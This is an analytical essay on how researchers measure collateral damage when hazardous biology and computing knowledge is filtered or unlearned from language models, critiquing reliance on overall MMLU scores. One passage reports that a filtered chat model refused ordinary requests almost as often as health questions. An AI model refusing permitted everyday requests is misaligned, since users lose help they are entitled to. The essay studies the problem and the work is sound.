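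These are the most direct measurements of how much missing knowledge hurts a model's performance in a neighbouring subject, and the loss was small. But biology and medicine may be easier to separate than introductory and expert virology. Rathi and Radford counted MMLU's virology exam as medicine, alongside anatomy, medical genetics, clinical knowledge and the two medicine exams. They meant to remove virology, so its score can't measure collateral damage here.

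With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions as about four times less coherent and relevant. The paper gives the fall in correctness as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another. Answers to ordinary requests with no medical content did not get much worse.

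Some of the health answers were nonsense. One model called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". A small model that never learned a subject can also write nonsense about it, so incoherent answers, like those Ko and colleagues got from Zephyr-7B after RMU, don't prove that a method did excess damage. The argument is weaker for Zephyr-7B, which is much larger and was trained on a lot of harmless text about viruses.

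Rathi and Radford also applied RMU to unfiltered models of the same sizes, with medical papers as the forget set and old books from Project Gutenberg as the retain set. RMU made the models much worse at predicting medical text than filtering did. But when Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter versions on medical papers, the RMU model caught up with the unfiltered one after one-thirteenth as many tokens as the model with token removal. The knowledge was therefore easier to restore after RMU, which suggests that much of the extra damage didn't make the models safer in any lasting way. The experiment covered only medical text, so it doesn't show how much RMU reduced the models' knowledge of biology.

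Filtering can have side effects that exams don't measure. When Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, the model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and its other refusals did not rise notably. But all the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both would find it hard to teach the model to discuss one and refuse the other.

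Rathi and Radford think dual-use knowledge is hard to filter well. Like Li and colleagues, they suggest giving trusted users a fuller model than the public gets. Restoring the missing material should take much less compute than training a new model from scratch, because most of the filter's effect appears early in training.

They also discuss gradient routing, an alternative that keeps the hazardous texts and tries to confine what the model learns from them to a separate part of the network, which a developer could then remove. In principle, what the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text would end up in that part too, so labelling mistakes would matter less. The models with and without that part would come from a single training run, so the comparison would avoid the variation between runs that adds noise to the MMLU scores of O'Brien and colleagues.

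### Why results from different papers don't compare

The strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the full WMDP biology score by 12.9. RMU on Zephyr-7B, as Dang and colleagues ran it, lowered them by 1.3 and 34.9 points. The filter therefore lost about 3.5 times as much on MMLU for each point removed from the biology score, though this ratio may not be a sound way to rank the methods.

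The ranking is unsound. The baseline on WMDP biology was 52.8% for the filtered models and 63.7% for Zephyr-7B, so Zephyr-7B's score could fall further. Some of RMU's 34.9 points probably reflect a lost ability to use clues in the answer options, which a perfect removal would leave intact. The 1.7 points for the filter are the difference between two separate training runs and may be partly chance, while the 1.3 points for RMU are the difference in one model before and after the procedure. The MMLU average also doesn't show most of RMU's effect on virology. The results of Rathi and Radford are even harder to compare, because they removed a different subject from much smaller models.

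### What developers report

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. They report that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the level of guessing, and that beneficial capabilities were preserved.

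An unofficial summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives the scores as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points, which matches the 33% reduction. The summary lists MMLU, code and prose as the tests of retained ability. None of these isolates virology, medicine or chemistry, so a removal this modest could cause a real loss in one of those subjects without changing the results of these tests.

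Other developers have disclosed less. O'Brien and colleagues list 2025 reports by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic that mention filtering harmful content out of training data, but found that none gives precise details of what the developer filtered, how much, or how it evaluated the result. Without an unfiltered version of the same model to test, outsiders can't tell whether filtering caused a commercial system's weakness in an area of virology or whether the system would have been weak there anyway.

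## Why the retention scores in method papers hide the losses

After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored at about chance level on MMLU's virology exam, but its score on the whole of MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Most papers that propose a removal method report only the overall score.

### What two ruined subjects do to the average

MMLU has 14,079 test questions, of which 100 are on computer security and 166 on virology. The virology scores that Li, Pan and colleagues published are consistent with 166 questions, since 52.4%, 57.2% and 22.3% correspond to 87, 95 and 37 correct answers. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by 26.5 points in virology and 20 points in computer security.

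There are two common ways to combine subject results into one number. The pooled average divides the number of correct answers by the number of questions, so subjects with more questions count for more. The subject average is the mean of the 57 subject scores, so every subject counts equally.

| RMU on Zephyr-7B | Points lost | Answers lost | Fall in pooled average | Fall in subject average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
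| Virology (166 questions) | 26.5 | 44 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Computer security (100 questions) | 20 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Both | | 64 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

The same damage lowers the subject average almost twice as much as the pooled average, but it lowers both by less than one point. Even a model that fell from a perfect score to zero in both subjects would lose only 1.9 points of the pooled average.

Method papers seldom specify which average they report. Current versions of EleutherAI's evaluation harness, the usual tool for these tests, pool all the questions by default, as does the scoring script that Hendrycks and colleagues released with the MMLU exam. Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, averaged the subject scores instead.

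A smaller loss spread over more subjects is just as hard to see. Virology, college biology, anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, college chemistry, college computer science and computer security together have 1,183 questions. If a model lost 10 points in each, its pooled average would fall by 0.8 points.

Rounding then hides much of the remaining loss. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which both propose unlearning methods, report MMLU to two decimal places, for example as 0.54. A step of 0.01 is 141 questions, more than twice the number of correct answers that Zephyr-7B lost in virology and computer security together.

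### What seven recent papers report

Li, Pan and colleagues published scores by subject in 2024 and pointed out the damage in them. Later authors have mostly reported only the overall score. The table covers seven papers from October 2025 onward whose experiments removed WMDP knowledge.

| Paper | Hazardous knowledge removed | Measure of retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Wang and colleagues | biology, computing | overall MMLU |
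| Batorski and Swoboda | biology | overall MMLU |
| *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* | biology, computing | overall MMLU, with and without earlier conversation |
| Wang and colleagues (UUE) | biology, computing | overall MMLU |
| Xu and colleagues (BiForget) | biology, computing | overall MMLU |
| Sondej and colleagues (RepSelect) | biology | overall MMLU, word overlap on 57 web passages |
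| Li, Zhang and colleagues (AGTAO) | computing | overall MMLU, college computer science, computer security |

None of the six papers that removed biology knowledge reports a virology score. Only one of the seven papers reports scores for named MMLU subjects near its target. It removed computing knowledge and reported the two computing exams. Seven papers are a small, unsystematic sample, and studies designed to find damage, such as those of Ko and colleagues or Kale and Harris, do test knowledge close to the target. The gap is in the papers that propose methods, which a developer would consult when choosing one.

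Retention scores hide losses partly because researchers copy one another's tests. Batorski and Swoboda follow the protocol of the paper that introduced SimNPO, which compares accuracy on WMDP biology with accuracy on MMLU. Both they and Li, Wang and colleagues use OpenUnlearning, a public toolkit for running and scoring these methods. Sharing a protocol makes methods easier to compare, but it also means that few people ask whether the protocol measures the right thing. Li, Wang and colleagues describe the goal on WMDP as suppressing hazardous abilities while keeping broader knowledge in adjacent fields, such as general biology and programming, but they check retention with one score over 57 subjects.

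Some headline figures also average across benchmarks. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports its method's advantage as an average gain of 24.57% on Llama models and 33.27% on Qwen models across three benchmarks. Only one, WMDP, concerns hazardous knowledge. The other two test whether a model forgets invented authors, news articles and the Harry Potter books. Readers cannot use such an average to work out how much virology knowledge a model lost.

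### Choosing settings by the score in the results table

Every removal method has settings, such as how strongly to change the model and for how long, and researchers try many before they publish one. If they choose by overall MMLU score, changes in a small subject's score have almost no effect on the choice.

Batorski and Swoboda describe their selection rule exactly, which makes it possible to work out what it rewards. A 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, writes 10 candidate loss functions. The researchers train a copy of the target model with each one and test it. The best five candidates get five variants each, and the best three of those get ten more each, for a total of 65. The ranking at every stage uses this score:

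s = ½ · utility + ½ · forgetting

For WMDP, utility is MMLU accuracy and forgetting is 1 minus accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Consider two candidates that differ only in that one of them ruins virology and computer security as badly as RMU did on Zephyr-7B. Its MMLU accuracy is 0.45 points lower. It wins anyway if the model also gets six fewer of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions right. (This assumes that the MMLU figure enters the formula unscaled. The paper calls it a normalised summary.)

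The winning loss function lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on WMDP biology from 73% to 25% and on MMLU from 65% to 53%. The 12-point fall in MMLU means about 1,700 fewer correct answers, ten times the number of questions in the virology exam, so most of the losses were in other subjects. The overall score does not show which ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues tuned their own methods and the ones they compared them with by grid search, which tries every combination from a list of settings. For RMU, the list had seven strengths and three layers. They ranked the results by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score, which is low whenever either is low. Tuning the other methods is fairer than running them with settings meant for another model, as Lang and colleagues did with RMU. But tuning can only protect the abilities that the utility score measures, and on WMDP that score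 is MMLU.

Choosing the best of many runs also tends to overstate retention, because the best score is usually due in part to luck. The effect is small for MMLU as a whole, where the standard error is only about 0.4 points. On a 100-question exam such as computer security, the standard error is about 5 points, so a researcher who chose settings by that score and then reported it could overstate the retained knowledge considerably. Hendrycks and colleagues provided 1,540 separate validation questions for choosing settings, but that is only about 27 per subject.

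A related problem is that some tests repeat the training material. Ko and colleagues used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA as the retain set for three of their models. A good TruthfulQA score from those models shows that training preserved performance on those questions, but not whether it preserved other knowledge. Easley and Farquhar's test of general computing has a milder form of the same weakness.

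The forget set can also overlap with the test. In Batorski and Swoboda's WMDP experiment, the forget set consists of the WMDP biology questions, so the model is trained against the same answers it is later tested on. A score of 25% may partly reflect that the model now gets these particular questions wrong. If the model has lost less knowledge than that score suggests, the retention score makes the method look better than it is, because it measures the damage from removing less.

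### Questions asked one at a time

The standard MMLU test asks each question separately, but people usually ask an assistant several things in a row. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* tested whether this matters. A simulated user first asked the model a series of questions, told it after each answer whether it was correct, and supplied the right answer if it was not. The researchers then added one MMLU question to the conversation and scored only that. The table gives MMLU accuracy (%) for the original models and for versions after RMU had removed hazardous biology knowledge.

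| Model | No earlier conversation | After multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | After open questions on hazardous biology | After multiple-choice questions on sociology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 55.2 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 56.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 54.3 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 57.4 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 55.2 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 60.9 |

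On the usual test, RMU lowered the two models' scores by one and two points. After a few turns on hazardous biology, both did no better than guessing on the entire exam, including law and history. The Llama model's accuracy was the same to two decimal places after both kinds of biology conversation, which suggests that it chose the same letter for every question. These results agree with Dang and colleagues' account, in which RMU scrambles any text that resembles the forget set, because the earlier turns are still part of the model's input when it answers the next question.

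This is the largest hidden loss in any of the seven papers, but it depends on what the user said first. The earlier questions came from WMDP, so they were hazardous by design. Nobody has tested whether a student's harmless question about influenza would also degrade the answer to the student's next question. If it did, the loss would affect anyone who mentioned a virus before asking about something else.

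Multiple-choice scores also miss the gibberish that Ko and colleagues found in written answers. Li, Wang and colleagues show that other automatic scores can miss gibberish too. After gradient ascent on facts about fictional authors, Llama 3.1 8B answered every kind of question, including which city has the Acropolis, by repeating the word "always". Three standard measures of forgetting still gave it 0.00, the best possible score.

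They responded by having Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, grade how natural the answers sounded, and they included a gibberish classifier in their utility score for the invented authors. Their WMDP results use neither check and measure retained ability by MMLU accuracy alone, so the evaluation would miss nonsensical answers about real viruses.

### How much a 100-question exam can show

Scores on the nearby subjects have weaknesses of their own, and the most obvious is noise. The 95% margin around a single score p on an exam of n questions is:

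margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a score of 50%, the margin is 9.8 points either way on a 100-question exam, 7.6 points on the virology exam and 0.8 points on the whole of MMLU. For a before-and-after comparison on the same questions, what matters is how many answers changed. If b answers went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, then:

margin of the loss = 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

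Zephyr-7B got 87 virology questions right before RMU and 43 after. If it was guessing after RMU, it would have kept about 22 of its 87 correct answers by luck. About 65 answers would then have gone from right to wrong (b) and about 21 from wrong to right (c). On that assumption, the loss of 26.5 points has a margin of error of about 10 points. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, but it is not plausibly due to chance.

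Moderate losses are harder to detect. If a model loses 10 answers on a 100-question exam and gains 5, the net loss is 5 points and the margin of error is 7.5. Measuring a 5-point loss to within 2 points, with the same share of answers changing, would take about 1,400 questions. The 1,932 retained questions of Lang and colleagues are enough, but no single MMLU subject near the removed material has nearly that many. MMLU's subject exams can therefore show that a model's knowledge of a subject has collapsed, but not that it is undamaged.

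The virology exam also contains many bad questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), a manual review of the questions and answer keys, found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed, compared with an estimated rate of about 6.5% for MMLU as a whole. The errors include wrong answer keys, unclear wording and questions with more than one right answer.

These faults could make the measured virology loss either too small or too large. It would be too small if the faulty questions contributed only noise. In the extreme case, where Zephyr-7B scored 25% on the faulty questions both before and after RMU, its score on the sound questions would have fallen from 89% to 27%, a loss of 62 points instead of 26.5. A 7-billion-parameter model probably doesn't know 89% of the sound answers, and many of the faulty questions presumably still measure some knowledge, so the true loss is likely below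 62 points.

Bad exam questions would exaggerate the drop in score if the model had seen copies of the exam during training and memorised wrong answers from the key. RMU would then lower the score by removing those errors, which are no use to a student. Without a change like this, bad questions can't produce a collapse, because the model answered the same questions before and after RMU.

Dropping the bad questions would leave too few for a reliable score. If the review's 57% error rate held for the whole exam, about 71 sound questions would remain, and the margin of error around a score of 50% would grow to about 12 points. Reliably measuring what happens to introductory virology knowledge therefore requires new questions.

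### The case for a single broad score

Li, Wang and colleagues describe MMLU as a "sanity check" on retained ability, and the total score works well for that purpose because it quickly exposes a general collapse. In Batorski and Swoboda's experiments, gradient difference lowered WMDP biology accuracy to 27%, a good result by itself, but MMLU also fell to 26%, which showed that the model was no longer usable. Testing only subjects close to the removed knowledge might also miss unexpected damage, such as the loss of everyday knowledge that Ko and colleagues found in Mistral-7B.

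A single total score on 14,079 questions also leaves less room for selective reporting. Among 57 separate subject scores, about three would fall outside a 95% margin by chance alone. If researchers hadn't said in advance which subjects mattered, either critics or authors could single out the scores that suited them.

Extra work is a weaker reason to report only the total score. A researcher who runs the whole exam already has every subject score, and the EleutherAI harness prints them along with the total. Adding the virology and computer security scores to a paper takes two more columns and no more computing.

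Overall MMLU scores also support hardly any comparisons between papers, though they can be compared within one paper, where every model took the test in the same way. Batorski and Swoboda report 65% for the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* reports 57.4% for the same model, probably because the prompts differed. That gap of about 7.6 points is more than 15 times the amount by which RMU's virology and computer security losses lowered Zephyr-7B's pooled average.

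The total MMLU score is worth keeping as a test for collapse, but it is a poor basis for ranking methods that pass that test. Li, Wang and colleagues report 54% on MMLU for their better method on Zephyr-7B and 55% for RMU, yet one of the two could have kept introductory virology while the other lost it.

### What a fair report would contain

Researchers should name the nearby subjects before the experiment, which answers the objection about picking out the worst scores. For biology, these would be at least virology, college biology, medical genetics and one of the medicine exams. For computing, they would be computer security and college computer science, and for chemistry, high school and college chemistry. The settings should be chosen using different questions from those in the results table.

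Without a confidence interval, a 4-point fall on 100 questions looks the same in a table as a 4-point fall on 14,079, but the first is probably noise and the second is a net loss of about 560 correct answers. Readers could calculate the interval themselves if papers reported how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. When an exam is too small to detect a moderate loss, the paper should state that instead of calling the subject preserved.

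Retention tests should include written answers to harmless questions close to the removed material, with some questions following an earlier turn on the same topic. The grading also needs checking. Li, Wang and colleagues asked their grader to compare each answer with the one the model was meant to forget. They told it that a higher score is better and that the top score means identical meaning, although an identical answer means that the model forgot nothing. Kale and Harris had to rewrite their grading instructions before their graders agreed well with people.

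Retention scores mean little without the amount of knowledge removed, because weak removal nearly always does little damage. Batorski and Swoboda report results for two loss functions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The one they had developed on data about invented authors left the model with 33% accuracy on WMDP biology and 62% on MMLU. The one they developed for WMDP left it with 25% and 53%. The second model answered about 100 fewer hazardous questions correctly, but also nearly 1,300 fewer harmless ones. Some of those 100 questions may not have required hazardous knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on filtered data still scored about 40% on WMDP biology. If papers reported scores on nearby subjects at two or three levels of removal, developers could see how much the last few points of removal damage those subjects.
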